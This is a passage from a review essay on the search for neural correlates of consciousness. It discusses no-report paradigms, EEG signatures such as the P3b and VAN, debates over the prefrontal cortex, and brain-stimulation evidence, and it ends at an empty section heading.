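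Chen and colleagues then recorded EEG from 20 people and added a condition in which participants reported patches with a true contrast of 0.3. Participants remembered these patches as fainter than the original ones (0.39 compared with 0.60), but they still produced a P3b, and its size did not differ reliably between the two. A fainter appearance therefore doesn't seem to explain why the P3b vanished without a report. But lowering the contrast isn't the same as withdrawing attention, and people may have forgotten the unattended patches faster.

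Together, these experiments make the P3b a poor candidate for the correlate of seeing. It depends much more on whether people need a stimulus for a task than on whether they see it. The P3b is only one part of the brain activity that occurs after 300 milliseconds, so other activity at the same time could still belong to the correlate.

### The VAN and attention

The VAN has fared better. In the masking experiment, it appeared for seen stimuli whether or not people needed them for the task, and was absent for unseen ones. But it was about twice as large for relevant squares as for irrelevant ones, and about 60 per cent larger for relevant red lines than for irrelevant ones. People saw both relevant and irrelevant 300-millisecond stimuli almost every time, so a difference in how often they saw them can't explain the larger VAN.

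Attention might have made the squares look clearer, in which case a larger VAN could reflect a stronger experience. The VAN might instead reflect both experience and attention, or attention alone. Even an irrelevant square can attract attention once a person sees it. Pitts and colleagues left open whether the VAN reflects awareness or attention to an object.

People were searching for the masked squares, which were relevant but unseen, and the squares still produced no VAN, so searching isn't enough to produce the signal. But the masked squares also failed to produce a reliable version of the earlier negative voltage that researchers link to combining lines into a contour. Unnoticed squares in the inattentional blindness experiment did produce it. The mask may therefore have stopped processing before there was a shape for attention to select, so the missing VAN could reflect either a lack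 of attention to the shape or a lack of awareness.

The VAN is now the stronger of the two EEG candidates, partly because it still appears when participants don't have to report what they see. It could still be a prerequisite for consciousness or an early consequence of it.

### A response that splits in two

Without the P3b, late brain activity might distinguish conscious from unconscious perception only when people have a task. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) tested this with sounds in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. Twenty people heard short vowels in continuous noise, at five levels around the threshold of hearing. In an active session, they identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In a passive session, they heard the same vowels but did only unrelated tasks, such as answering quiz questions.

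The researchers wanted to know whether the response to a vowel grows gradually with its loudness or splits into two outcomes, high activity on some trials and baseline activity on others. The average response can't distinguish these possibilities, because an average over a changing mixture of high and low trials can also rise gradually. The variation between trials is more informative. Suppose a fraction p of trials has high activity, the two outcomes differ by Δ on average, and activity varies around each with a standard deviation of σ. Then:

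variance = σ² + p(1 − p)Δ²

The second term is zero when all trials have the same outcome, and largest when the two outcomes are equally common. If σ is 1 and Δ is 3, for example, the overall standard deviation is 1 for sounds that people always or never hear, but about 1.8 for sounds that they hear half the time. A split should therefore produce a peak in variability near the threshold.

Sergent and colleagues found this peak from about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the vowel began. In the active session, a model with a gradual response fitted the data better before 250 milliseconds, and a model with two outcomes fitted better from 250 to 700 milliseconds. The outcome on each trial also predicted whether people reported hearing the vowel.

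In the passive session, the central positive voltage typical of the P3 (also called the P300) disappeared, but other late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds. Variability again peaked, though at slightly louder levels, as expected when people pay less attention to sounds. Classifiers trained on the active session captured almost all of the late activity in the passive session, but those trained on the passive session missed a substantial part of the late activity in the active one. This result would be expected if both sessions share a core process and the task adds more activity.

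At random moments in the passive session, the researchers asked people what was on their minds, and 19 per cent of the time they answered that it was the sound. Brain activity 250 to 700 milliseconds after the preceding vowel predicted whether they would give that answer. Seven other people, who had never done the active task, showed the same pattern, so the late activity doesn't seem to be a habit left over from reporting.

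These results make it unlikely that the split comes only from choosing an answer. However, people were still reporting when they answered the occasional question about their thoughts, and a sound they were thinking about had probably also caught their attention. Sergent and colleagues interpret the split as a sign of conscious access. Someone who thinks experience can occur without access could place the experience earlier, when the response was still gradual.

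The location of the shared activity is also uncertain. The researchers traced it to temporal and lower frontal areas in both sessions. The supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, became active only during the task. EEG locates activity poorly, and the researchers accept that the apparent frontal activity may have come from the temporal lobe.

### Recordings from inside the skull

Stockart and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, published between 2001 and 2025, that recorded neural activity from inside the human skull. Many found stronger prefrontal activity when participants saw the stimulus, but most required participants to report their perception. Only a few compared conscious and unconscious perception without requiring reports.

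One of these was the reviewers' experiment with 29 patients, who looked at faint faces under three sets of instructions. In the first, patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face, and the researchers trained classifiers to tell trials with a seen face from trials with an unseen one. In the second, patients answered after a delay, and the same classifiers still worked in every region the researchers examined. In the third, patients gave no reports and saw faces at two strengths. The classifiers could distinguish the stronger faces from the weaker ones only in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, and not in parietal or frontal cortex.

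In studies of touch, by contrast, activity outside the classic sensory areas can remain when people don't report. In 30 patients who received weak electrical stimulation of a nerve in the arm, activity in several parietal areas and in the motor and premotor cortex varied with the strength of the stimulation, with or without reports. In another patient, individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex fired more for vibrations that the patient felt, and also responded to the strength of vibrations when the patient gave no reports. However, the link between activity and strength doesn't show that the activity reflects experience.

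Another study, of nine patients, shows how hard such results can be to interpret. The patients looked at a ring that was visible or invisible depending on the contrast of the ring before it. In occipital, temporal and frontal areas, fast activity, which is often a sign of local neuronal firing, increased for the invisible ring and decreased for the visible one. Stockart and colleagues suggest that the patients' later task, reporting when the ring disappeared, may have made its apparent absence important to them.

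Clearly visible pictures provide more evidence of prefrontal involvement. The Cogitate study found that prefrontal activity briefly carried information about pictures irrelevant to the task. Vishne and colleagues found such information even for individual pictures, although their task required participants to recognize only categories. Their participants still had to decide whether each picture was a target. Vishne and colleagues also mention an experiment by Dellert and colleagues (2021) that found prefrontal effects of awareness in people who gave no reports. When every picture is clearly visible, there are no unseen trials for comparison, so the prefrontal response could also include unconscious processing.

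The evidence no longer supports the claim that prefrontal activity disappears when people don't report, but it also doesn't establish that this activity is part of the correlate. Some theorists suggest that prefrontal activity points to a sensory representation without containing its content, so failing to decode the content there doesn't rule out a role in experience.

The ventral visual cortex also has problems as a candidate. In an experiment with six patients, people were more likely to say they could see a picture when it was clearer or when they had been shown it before. Of the seven recording sites that responded more strongly to one category of picture, six became more active when the picture was clearer, but none became more active after earlier exposure. Activity at these sites might therefore reflect a prerequisite, unless earlier exposure changed only what people reported. Even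 if the ventral visual cortex is part of the correlate, it might not be sufficient without frontal areas.

### Limits of the method

Researchers calibrate eye movements and other indirect measures against reports, so these measures still depend partly on reports. But participants don't have to report during the recordings that researchers later analyse, which removes much of the activity due to reporting. Indirect measures do misclassify some trials. If an eye measure misclassifies 10 per cent of seen trials and 10 per cent of unseen ones, and there are equally many of each, the measured difference in brain activity between the two falls to 80 per cent of its true size.

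*The No-Report Paradigm* also notes that pupil size and eye movements can change with unconscious processing. Combining methods can help, because inattentional blindness experiments don't depend on eye measures, and eye measures don't depend on people's memory of a long block. But no combination will detect an experience that people would always deny having. Pitts and colleagues classify such perception as preconscious, which settles by definition something that Block disputes.

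A second limit is that the recordings may be too weak to detect a difference that exists. Researchers can check whether the same electrodes detect it when people report, as Stockart and colleagues' frontal recordings did. But the no-report comparison may still be weaker when it compares stimulus strengths rather than seen and unseen trials. If people see a strong face on 70 per cent of trials and a weak one on 30 per cent, comparing the two strengths reveals only 40 per cent of the full difference between seen and unseen trials. If people pay less attention when nobody asks, and see the faces on only 50 and 20 per cent of trials, the comparison reveals only 30 per cent. As with comparing routes, more sensitive recordings and a direct test of whether the difference has changed both help, but neither can rule out a small group of neurons that the electrodes missed.

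People may also have a different experience when nobody asks about it. *The No-Report Paradigm* argues that passive viewers soon start to daydream. It suggests that in Frässle and colleagues' study, people's own thoughts may have occupied the middle frontal gyrus, so that its activity no longer differed between rivalry and replay. The answers in Sergent and colleagues' passive session show that daydreaming is a risk. Experimenters can reduce it by giving people another task, as Pitts and colleagues did, or a cross to follow, as Hesse and Tsao did with monkeys. They can also measure how the experience changes, as Chen and colleagues tried to do. But keeping people attentive makes them more likely to go on thinking about what they see even though nobody has asked them to, a problem Block (2019) has emphasised.

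## Whether unreported thought can be ruled out

Prefrontal activity that remains when subjects don't have to report could still reflect thought instead of experience. Block called this the "bored monkey" problem in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019). Monkeys in rivalry experiments like the one by Kapoor and colleagues spend hours watching gratings move up and down, with nothing to do but keep their eyes still. A person in that position might well think "up" or "down" each time the direction changed. Researchers could then decode the direction from prefrontal neurons even if those neurons had no part in seeing it.

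Only thoughts that vary with what the animal sees would have this effect. Daydreams about lunch wouldn't, because they are equally likely during upward and downward motion. They would add noise but no systematic difference.

An experimenter can't stop a subject from thinking, but might be able to keep the subject's thoughts the same while the experience changes. Block called such an experiment a no-cognition paradigm, although it only has to remove thoughts that differ between the two experiences.

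### Rivalry that people don't notice

He thought one experiment had already come close. In *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015) asked whether frontal and parietal areas cause the switches in binocular rivalry or only respond to them, so they designed switches that people would hardly notice.

People viewed a different cloud of moving dots with each eye. The dots moved partly at random, but each cloud had an overall direction, at right angles to the other's. These directions changed every 300 milliseconds, so the motion seemed to jitter constantly. Every few seconds, the other eye became dominant and the person saw the other cloud. In one condition the clouds had different colours, which made these switches obvious. In the other they had the same colour, so a switch changed only the motion, which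 was already jittering. Phillips and Morales report in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms* (2020) that people detected the same-colour switches one-eighth as often, a rate that did not differ reliably from chance.

Brascamp and colleagues ran a separate experiment to check whether the two clouds had merged into one instead of producing rivalry. They showed one eye more dots than the other and asked people to judge how dense the dots were. The answers mostly matched the cloud in one eye, not a combination of the two.

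Brascamp and colleagues used fMRI to compare activity in periods that probably contained a switch with activity in periods that probably did not, across three overlapping attention networks in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. The difference was large for switches between different colours but much smaller for switches between clouds of the same colour, with no detectable difference in the prefrontal cortex. They concluded that the usual frontal and parietal activity is a consequence of switches, and that switches don't always depend on these areas.

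Block further concluded that if people's experience changed at each switch while their prefrontal activity did not, the prefrontal cortex may be involved in noticing a change but not in experiencing it. He accepted that fMRI might be too coarse to detect a change in the direction of the dots, and that recordings from the surface of the brain could still provide evidence for a prefrontal correlate.

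### Matching thoughts without removing them

Phillips and Morales agreed that no-report experiments allow unreported thought, but denied that this experiment rules it out. People could have thought about every change of direction they saw, including those caused by rivalry. The comparison would cancel out such thoughts only because they occurred equally often in both kinds of period, and it would cancel out any prefrontal part of the correlate in the same way.

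Some invented numbers show how little the comparison could reveal. Suppose the prefrontal cortex is essential for seeing motion, and its activity rises by one unit whenever the motion a person sees changes. In three seconds, the dots physically change direction ten times. A rivalry switch adds at most one more change, so the total is at most 11 units with a switch and 10 without. When the colours differ, the switch also adds a conspicuous change of a different kind, which could have a much larger effect. We would therefore expect the large difference with two colours and the negligible one with a single colour even if seeing required the prefrontal cortex.

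Phillips and Morales considered this a problem for any such design. An experimenter can match people's thoughts only by using conditions that people can't tell apart in the relevant respect. But then those who place the correlate in the prefrontal cortex will also predict the same prefrontal activity in both conditions.

They accepted that the experiment is evidence against a frontal cause of the switches. But sensory areas could determine when one image replaces another while the prefrontal cortex is still part of what makes the winning image conscious. Michel argues in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* (2022), a review that favours a prefrontal correlate, that a rivalry switch may require no more prefrontal activity than any other change in what a person sees. Those who place the correlate in the prefrontal cortex therefore need not predict extra activity there at each switch.

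### From transitions to contents

Block replied in *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem* (2020) that dots give people little to think about. Someone who sees a face alternate with a house can think "there is the face again", but people have no ready labels for different swirls of dots. This makes running commentary unlikely, though people might still register each new direction.

His main reply was that a finding about transitions can also count against a theory about contents:

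1. In rivalry, mutual inhibition keeps one group of neurons dominant until it adapts and a stronger group replaces it.
2. A physical change in the dots involves no such struggle.
3. Wherever the brain represents the contents of experience, rivalry switches should therefore differ from physical changes.
4. The prefrontal cortex showed no such difference, so it does not represent those contents.

Panagiotaropoulos, Dwarakanath and Kapoor, in *Prefrontal Cortex and Consciousness* (2020), rejected the third step, arguing that the competition could occur unconsciously in early sensory areas while prefrontal neurons represent only the result. They noted that the theory of mutual inhibition originally concerned neurons in early visual areas that each respond to one eye.

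I think this objection succeeds.

 

The 2019 paper itself explains that rivalry usually depends on features represented in parts of the visual cortex that process input from one eye. In the dot experiment, each direction lasted only 300 milliseconds, so neurons tuned to a direction had little time to adapt. Only the dominance of one eye lasted for seconds, and the prefrontal cortex could represent what a person sees without representing which eye the input comes from.

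Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues also disputed the fourth step. In their recordings from monkeys, prefrontal activity fluctuated before spontaneous switches in rivalry, but not before physical changes of the image. Weilnhammer, Fritsch and colleagues (2021) reported similar evidence in people in *An active role of inferior frontal cortex in conscious experience*. When people viewed displays that alternated between two appearances, a visual motion area passed signals of conflict to the inferior frontal cortex, which sent back signals that resolved it. Michel adds that magnetic stimulation of this frontal area made switches less frequent. These findings are good evidence that the prefrontal cortex can help to cause switches, even if it doesn't always do so. It would then be a prerequisite for what people see next, and might also be part of the correlate.

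### Copies, pointers and automatic thoughts

Block's *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024) extended the argument to all attempts to read the contents of experience from prefrontal activity. He argued that failures are weaker evidence against prefrontal theories, and successes weaker evidence for them, than many researchers assume.

Failures matter less if prefrontal activity only points to sensory representations, as some theorists suggest. Michel compares this to a light switch, whose position shows whether the light is on but not what is in the room. Block uses the term "pointer", which in computing means the stored address of information kept elsewhere. A prefrontal pointer would lead to a representation of a face in the visual cortex without copying it. Higher-order theorists have proposed versions of this, and supporters of global workspace theory could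 adopt it too.

Pointers also avoid a problem with copies. If the brain held two representations of everything a person consciously sees, the two should sometimes conflict, and Block knows of no convincing case of this. A mixed theory is also possible, in which the prefrontal cortex holds copies of general contents such as "face" and pointers to the details. This would fit the Cogitate recordings, in which prefrontal activity distinguished categories but not individual pictures.

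The drawback is that decoding can no longer count against the theory. Michel suggests that if the prefrontal cortex recruits sensory representations, some interaction between the two, such as feedback or synchrony, should be part of the correlate, so finding none could count against the theory. Electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex offers another test.

Block considers successful decoding weak support because of the bored monkey problem. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues had found it implausible that bored monkeys would have the same thought every time they saw the same direction, especially since the animals had never learned to link directions with responses. Block answered that the thoughts could be automatic, just as people usually can't help recognising a familiar word. This reply makes the problem more credible but harder to test, and some theorists would count automatic recognition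 as part of the experience.

Bellet and colleagues tried to leave no time for such thoughts by showing monkeys ten pictures a second, each masking the one before. They could still decode each picture from prefrontal activity 60 milliseconds after it appeared. Block replied that activity this early probably belongs to the unconscious forward sweep, and that the brain can go on processing one picture while it starts on the next. If he is right about the forward sweep, prefrontal neurons can carry information about a picture that reflects neither experience nor thought. Successful decoding would then be weaker evidence of experience, but unreported thought would not be the only other explanation for it.

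### Evidence for an unnoticed experience

All sides need a way to tell whether people experienced a change they didn't notice. Block looked for evidence in an experiment in which Sergent and colleagues played vowels to people who were doing something else. When asked what was on their minds, only 16 per cent named the sound at its faintest and 33 per cent at its loudest. But at some volumes where most people did not name the sound, they could identify about 95 per cent of the vowels when that was their task. Block suggests that they heard the vowels without thinking about them, as a lecturer may hear a garbage truck outside while working out how to answer a question.

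This is possible, but the two figures come from different sessions. The shift to louder levels in the passive session suggests that people who can identify a vowel when they listen for it may not hear it when they are busy with a quiz.

For the dots, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues argued that the unnoticed switches were probably unconscious. Activity in V1 follows rivalry even between invisible patterns, and it alternates between the two eyes' inputs in anaesthetised monkeys, so alternation in the visual cortex does not prove that experience is changing. Block had already answered a similar suggestion by saying that these dots were visible, and that he knew of no evidence that rivalry between visible images can occur without a change in conscious experience.

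The density judgements are better evidence. They suggest that people saw one eye's cloud at a time, and since the dominant eye changed, the motion they saw must have changed too, whether or not they recognised the change as a rivalry switch. Block calls the switches "accessible but mostly not accessed". People could have reported a change in the motion, but mostly could not tell which changes came from rivalry.

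However, people who judge density have access to the cloud they see. If they had the same access in the scanner, they probably did experience the switches, but they could also have registered each new direction, as Phillips and Morales argued. If they had no such access, their thoughts could not have followed the switches, but the density judgements would no longer be evidence that they experienced the switches. The experiment can't provide both the evidence of experience and the absence of thought that Block's conclusion requires. Other attempts to study experience apart from access face a similar difficulty.

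*The exclusionary approach to consciousness* suggests avoiding such faint and disputable changes. Researchers would use vivid stimuli, check that the experience stays the same, and vary something else, such as the need to report. They can then exclude activity that varies while the experience does not, such as the P3b. This gives firmer results, but it narrows the list of candidates without identifying the correlate.

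Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose to settle the matter by redefining consciousness to require both phenomenal content and access. On this view, any switch that people did not access was not an experience. The proposal could help combine sensory and cognitive theories, but a definition can't establish whether unaccessed motion feels like nothing, or whether people in the scanner had access to it.

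A more sensitive version of the dot experiment could test part of the dispute. Block recommended placing electrodes on the surface of the brain, but Phillips and Morales doubted that even these would pick out one extra change among so many. Researchers could instead try to decode the direction of motion that people see from moment to moment. If they could decode it from the visual cortex but never from prefrontal areas that were well covered by electrodes, the result would count against theories that require a prefrontal copy, but not against pointer theories. If they could decode it from both, automatic recognition would remain a possible explanation.

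## Testing the candidates that remain

Recordings show which brain activity accompanies an experience, but not whether the experience would occur without that activity. To find out, researchers have to suppress the activity or produce it artificially, and check whether the experience changes.

### What an intervention can show

The table shows the expected result for each kind of process. In the last column, the researcher activates one process while silencing the other two.

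| Process | Disabled | Activated | Activated alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Experience lost or less likely | Experience may occur, because the correlate follows | No experience |
| Correlate proper | Experience lost, unless another system can also produce it | Experience occurs | Experience occurs |
| Consequence | Experience remains | No experience, unless signals pass back to the correlate | No experience |

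If a person loses a process but still has the experience, the process was probably a consequence. Patients without a medial temporal lobe, for example, can still see. If the experience disappears, the process could be either a prerequisite or the correlate. A person might miss a faint face because something stopped them attending to it or because something silenced the cells that correspond to seeing it, and the result would look the same.

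Disabling a consequence can also look like a loss of experience if the researcher relies on that consequence to learn what the person saw. Someone who still experienced a face but could no longer form a judgement about it would not report seeing it.

Activation has a similar weakness, because activity spreads. Electrical stimulation of V1 makes people see flashes, but Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, note that the flash may depend on later areas that the stimulation also excites. To distinguish the correlate from its prerequisites and consequences, researchers would have to activate each process alone, which nobody can yet do in people.

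### Correlation and constitution

In 2014 Miller used the game of Jenga to show why disabling neural processes one at a time can't separate activity that constitutes an experience (what the experience consists of in the brain) from activity that merely accompanies it. In Jenga, players pull blocks from a tower until it falls. Each block stands for a neural process that correlates with a particular experience, and the tower's fall stands for the experience disappearing.

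Suppose six blocks only send signals to the neural basis of an experience, and any one of them is enough to sustain the experience. A researcher can remove five without effect, but removing the sixth ends the experience. That block seems to belong to the smallest sufficient set, although it only supplies input. Now suppose six blocks constitute the experience, but one alone would be enough. The researcher can again remove five without effect, and will wrongly exclude them from the set. Miller thinks this kind of redundancy is very likely within a brain area, because an experience may involve thousands or millions of neurons and is unlikely to need every one.

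He concludes that the smallest sufficient set should not be the final target of the science. The input block is a problem for the procedure rather than for the definition of the NCC, because if activating the other blocks directly would produce the experience, the input was never part of the smallest sufficient set. Redundancy does challenge the definition, since the NCC is defined as the smallest sufficient set and the normal brain may use a larger one.

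Despite his earlier pessimism, Miller accepted in 2014 that one combination of silencing and stimulating might do part of the job:

1. Map all the activity that correlates closely with the experience.
2. Silence all of it, but leave wakefulness and other background conditions intact.
3. Reactivate the silenced processes step by step until the person has the experience.

A prerequisite could not produce the experience in this procedure, because the processes it normally triggers would be inactive. The nearest existing tool is optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter chosen neurons so that light can excite or inhibit them. Using it this way in people without harming them is still a long way off.

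The procedure also couldn't distinguish redundant neurons from irrelevant ones, because switching on either changes nothing once the experience has appeared. And a group of neurons might fail to produce the experience alone because it needs working connections to other areas. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy suggested to Miller that redundant neurons are unimportant, since losing them makes no difference to the experience. Miller replied, correctly, that scientists would still want to know how much redundancy there is and why. But they would learn far more from finding one group of neurons that produces an experience by itself than from finding the exact boundaries of the whole set.

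A harder problem is that the person has to report the experience, so the systems for reporting must keep working. The experiment could show that activity in the visual cortex is enough for an experience when those systems are available, but not whether the experience would occur without them. People who identify consciousness with access deny that it would. Interventions can therefore do much to separate constitution from correlation, but their results still depend on report.

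### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Most of the intervention evidence concerns the prefrontal cortex. In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness* (2009), Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues tested patients with damage to limited parts of this region. They measured the threshold at which a masked target became visible, and used cues to check whether poor attention could explain any deficit. The patients had higher thresholds than normal with every kind of cue, especially after damage to the front of the left prefrontal cortex. The damage affected reported visibility more than accuracy, which was essentially normal once the researchers took reported visibility into account.

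This is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to seeing a masked target, or at least to reporting it. It does not show that the prefrontal cortex is part of the correlate, because losing a prerequisite would also raise the threshold. The larger effect on reports could reflect a stricter criterion for saying "seen". *Conscious perception in patients with prefrontal damage* likewise links damage in patients with right prefrontal lesions to the contrast they needed to perceive faint targets, but reports that such patients show no obvious clinical loss of consciousness.

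That absence is a serious problem for the view that all conscious seeing requires the prefrontal cortex. It isn't decisive, because most patients have damage on only one side, and Freeman and colleagues cite evidence that the other side can compensate. A region can also support consciousness by keeping the brain awake. *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia*, an animal study, found that inactivating the prefrontal cortex delayed waking, while inactivating the parietal cortex did not. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps maintain a background condition for experience, whatever its role in specific contents.

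### Magnetic stimulation

Magnetic pulses can briefly disrupt a brain area, leaving the brain less opportunity to reorganise. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied a rapid pattern of pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides. People judged whether a square was on the left and a diamond on the right, or the reverse, then rated how visible the shapes were. As Freeman and colleagues describe, the stimulation lowered the visibility ratings even when accuracy was the same. It also lowered metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's ratings distinguish their correct answers from their mistakes.

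Bor and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could not replicate the effect on metacognition. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters replied in 2018 that the new design was less likely to detect it. They added that the results had resembled the original ones until Bor and colleagues excluded about 30 per cent of their participants, and that such exclusions did not reduce false positives in simulations. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but the original result remains uncertain. If it is real, the prefrontal cortex might help people judge what they have seen without being involved in seeing it.

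De Graaf and colleagues separated two roles for the frontal lobe in 2011. They used an ambiguous moving figure which, like binocular rivalry, makes perception switch back and forth while the display stays the same. People either watched passively or tried to control the switches. Magnetic disruption of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affected voluntary control, but the researchers found no evidence that it affected switches during passive viewing.

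The effect on voluntary control makes the negative result more convincing because it shows that the pulses had an effect. Without such a check, if experience didn't change, the area might be irrelevant, or the pulses might have missed it or been too weak. Suppose that fully disrupting an area would reduce the share of targets people see from 60 to 40 per cent, but the stimulation works in only one participant in four. The average would fall by five percentage points, which a small experiment could easily fail to detect. Researchers therefore need an independent sign of disruption, such as a change in brain recordings or in another task that depends on the same area.

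A successful check doesn't prove that the disruption was complete. The pulses in de Graaf and colleagues' experiment may have been strong enough to disrupt deliberate control but too weak to disrupt perception. The question of what causes a switch is also separate from the question of what correlates with what the person sees between switches.

### Electrical stimulation inside the skull

Surgeons sometimes pass small currents through electrodes in the brains of awake patients, usually to locate the source of epileptic seizures. Raccah, Block and Fox, in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (2021), reviewed what patients experienced when this happened in the prefrontal cortex. They first worked out what each theory should predict for a patient looking at a doctor's face:

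- If the prefrontal cortex holds a copy of what the patient sees, stimulation should distort the face.
- If it holds pointers to sensory representations, stimulation might point to different sensory content or disrupt the monitoring of what is real.
- If it maintains and broadcasts information in a global workspace, stimulation should alter or interrupt what the patient sees.
- If sensory areas are enough, stimulation should leave the face unchanged, unless it affects wakefulness. It might still produce thoughts.

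The authors had to derive these predictions themselves, because most theorists had not said what stimulation should do.

Their largest dataset covered 1,537 electrode sites in 67 patients. Stimulation produced a noticeable effect at about 67 per cent of sites in the most responsive areas, such as the primary visual cortex, and at none of the sites at the very front of the brain. Patients almost never reported an effect from sham stimulation, in which no current flowed, so suggestion doesn't explain the effects of real stimulation.

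Stimulating some prefrontal areas did change what patients experienced. In 22 patients, stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, caused smells, tastes, bodily sensations and emotions, but never changes in vision. It had no effect at 83 per cent of the 172 sites. In two other patients, stimulating part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobe, caused a strong feeling of having to persevere through a challenge.

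Effects of stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex, which matters most to prefrontal theories of vision, were rare and mostly resembled thoughts. One patient suddenly thought of a children's summer game. Another thought of a person but could not describe their appearance and said the experience was not visual. The main exception was a patient who saw the doctor's face change into other faces. This patient had already seen faces while looking at the doctor's white coat, so the stimulation may have caused hallucinations instead of altering the perception of a real face.

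Raccah and colleagues took these results as a challenge to higher-order and workspace theories. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* cites the same evidence for the opposite conclusion, because stimulating the prefrontal cortex does produce some conscious experiences. The two readings partly concern different claims. The smells, emotions and thoughts produced by stimulation suggest that prefrontal areas contribute to some experiences, but they provide little evidence about whether every visual experience depends on those areas.

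Defenders of a prefrontal correlate can also question what the missing effects show. If neighbouring neurons prefer different images, a current that drives them all equally would not favour any one image. The current should still disrupt whatever the neurons represent, but other sites might compensate. Raccah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such currents mainly excite or inhibit neurons, or how far the effects spread.

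The patients receiving stimulation usually answered open questions, such as whether they had noticed any change. Such questions would probably not have revealed the deficits in Del Cul and colleagues' patients, which appeared with masked targets. The stimulation evidence therefore counts against large, obvious effects on vision, but much less against small changes in the threshold for seeing. Measuring that threshold during stimulation would be a fairer test.

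### A proposal to use focused ultrasound

Freeman and colleagues propose testing the prefrontal cortex with focused ultrasound, which sends pressure waves through the skull to a small target. At 500,000 cycles per second, the waves are about 3 millimetres long in brain tissue, which roughly sets the size of the smallest target. Magnetic pulses are less precise and can't selectively reach deep structures. Ultrasound may also excite or suppress activity, depending on how researchers set the pulses.

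In the main proposed experiment, healthy people would receive stimulation that suppresses the lateral prefrontal cortex in one condition and sham stimulation in another. Suppressing both sides would stop one from compensating for the other. Participants would do two detection tasks and rate their confidence. In the yes/no task, they would say whether a target had appeared. In the two-interval task, they would say which of two periods contained it.

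Signal detection theory predicts how performance on the two tasks should be related. In the two-interval task, people can subtract the internal signal in one period from the signal in the other. The difference averages d′ when the target comes in one period and −d′ when it comes in the other, so the two cases are 2d′ apart. Subtracting two equally noisy signals also multiplies the noise by √2. This gives:

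two-interval sensitivity = 2d′ / √2 = √2 × d′ ≈ 1.41 × d′

In blindsight, yes/no performance is much worse than this formula predicts. If suppressing the prefrontal cortex had the same effect in healthy people, they could still tell which interval contained the target but would often deny that it had appeared. For example, yes/no sensitivity might fall from 1 to 0.6 while two-interval sensitivity stayed at 1.41. The ratio of two-interval to yes/no sensitivity would then rise from 1.41 to 2.35.

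| Result of suppression | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| The ratio rises | The prefrontal cortex helps to distinguish seen from unseen |
| Confidence falls or tracks accuracy less well, but accuracy is unchanged | The prefrontal cortex contributes to awareness, or to judging it |
| Sensitivity falls equally in both tasks | The prefrontal cortex supports perception more generally, perhaps through attention |
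| Nothing changes, although recordings confirm strong suppression | The correlate lies elsewhere |

Freeman and colleagues would count a higher ratio as support for a prefrontal role in awareness, but an unstable criterion could produce the same result. If people's criterion for saying "yes" varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation 1.33 times that of the internal signal, yes/no sensitivity would fall from 1 to 0.6 even if the signals and the experience stayed the same. The two-interval task would avoid this problem because it requires no such criterion.

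Another of their proposals, closer to Miller's procedure, is to stimulate one part of the cortex to produce a sensation, such as a flash of light, while suppressing another part. If people still reported the flash with the prefrontal cortex suppressed, this would be strong evidence that activity elsewhere is sufficient for seeing it. If they didn't, the prefrontal cortex could be part of the correlate, a prerequisite, or necessary only for reporting the flash.

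Testing the remaining candidates with ultrasound depends on producing sensations reliably. One study found that ultrasound aimed at the primary visual cortex made people see light, but a more recent study found no visual sensations. The later study does not show that this area has no role in vision, and a null result in the prefrontal cortex would need to be interpreted just as carefully. Researchers also disagree about which settings excite neurons and which suppress them. The equipment can make audible sounds, and the effects may not last for the hundreds or thousands of trials that the detection tasks need.

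### Matching the structure of experience

Researchers can also test candidates without intervening, by checking whether the activity has the right structure. People experience red as more similar to orange than to green. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, argue that the correlate of colour experience must preserve such relations. The pattern of activity for red should be closer to the pattern for orange than to the pattern for green:

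distance(red, orange) < distance(red, green)

"Distance" here means how much the neural patterns differ, so the neurons for similar colours don't have to be close together. Several neural patterns may also correspond to the same experience.

Their worked case is a 2009 fMRI experiment by Brouwer and Heeger. People saw eight equally light colours from a ring in which neighbouring colours looked equally different. The researchers compared the activity patterns for these colours and plotted them in two dimensions. In V4, a visual area involved in colour, the patterns formed a closed loop that resembled the ring. In V1 they did not, and in MT+, a group of areas that respond to motion, they were arranged randomly.

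Yet a classifier could identify the colours better from V1 than from V4. V1 therefore carried more usable information about colour, but its arrangement of the colours matched experience less well. Fink and colleagues conclude that V1 probably processes colour before the experience, and that V4 is the best candidate of the three. Brouwer and Heeger later obtained a similar result using a different measure of the distances between colours.

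This test provides evidence that decoding doesn't, but it is better at ruling out areas with the wrong structure than at identifying the correlate. A prerequisite of the experience, a memory of the colours, or a judgement about their similarity could preserve the same relations as the experience. The measurements also limit the test, because a two-dimensional plot might miss a ring that exists in other dimensions, and fMRI can't show the responses of individual neurons.

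If the prefrontal cortex holds copies of colour experiences, it should have this structure too. Block noted in 2024 that researchers had decoded high-level features, but not low-level ones, from recent recordings of the prefrontal cortex, which makes detailed copies less likely. Fink and colleagues accept that the region might still be necessary as an enabling condition, while sensory areas determine which colour a person sees.

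### Ruling candidates out

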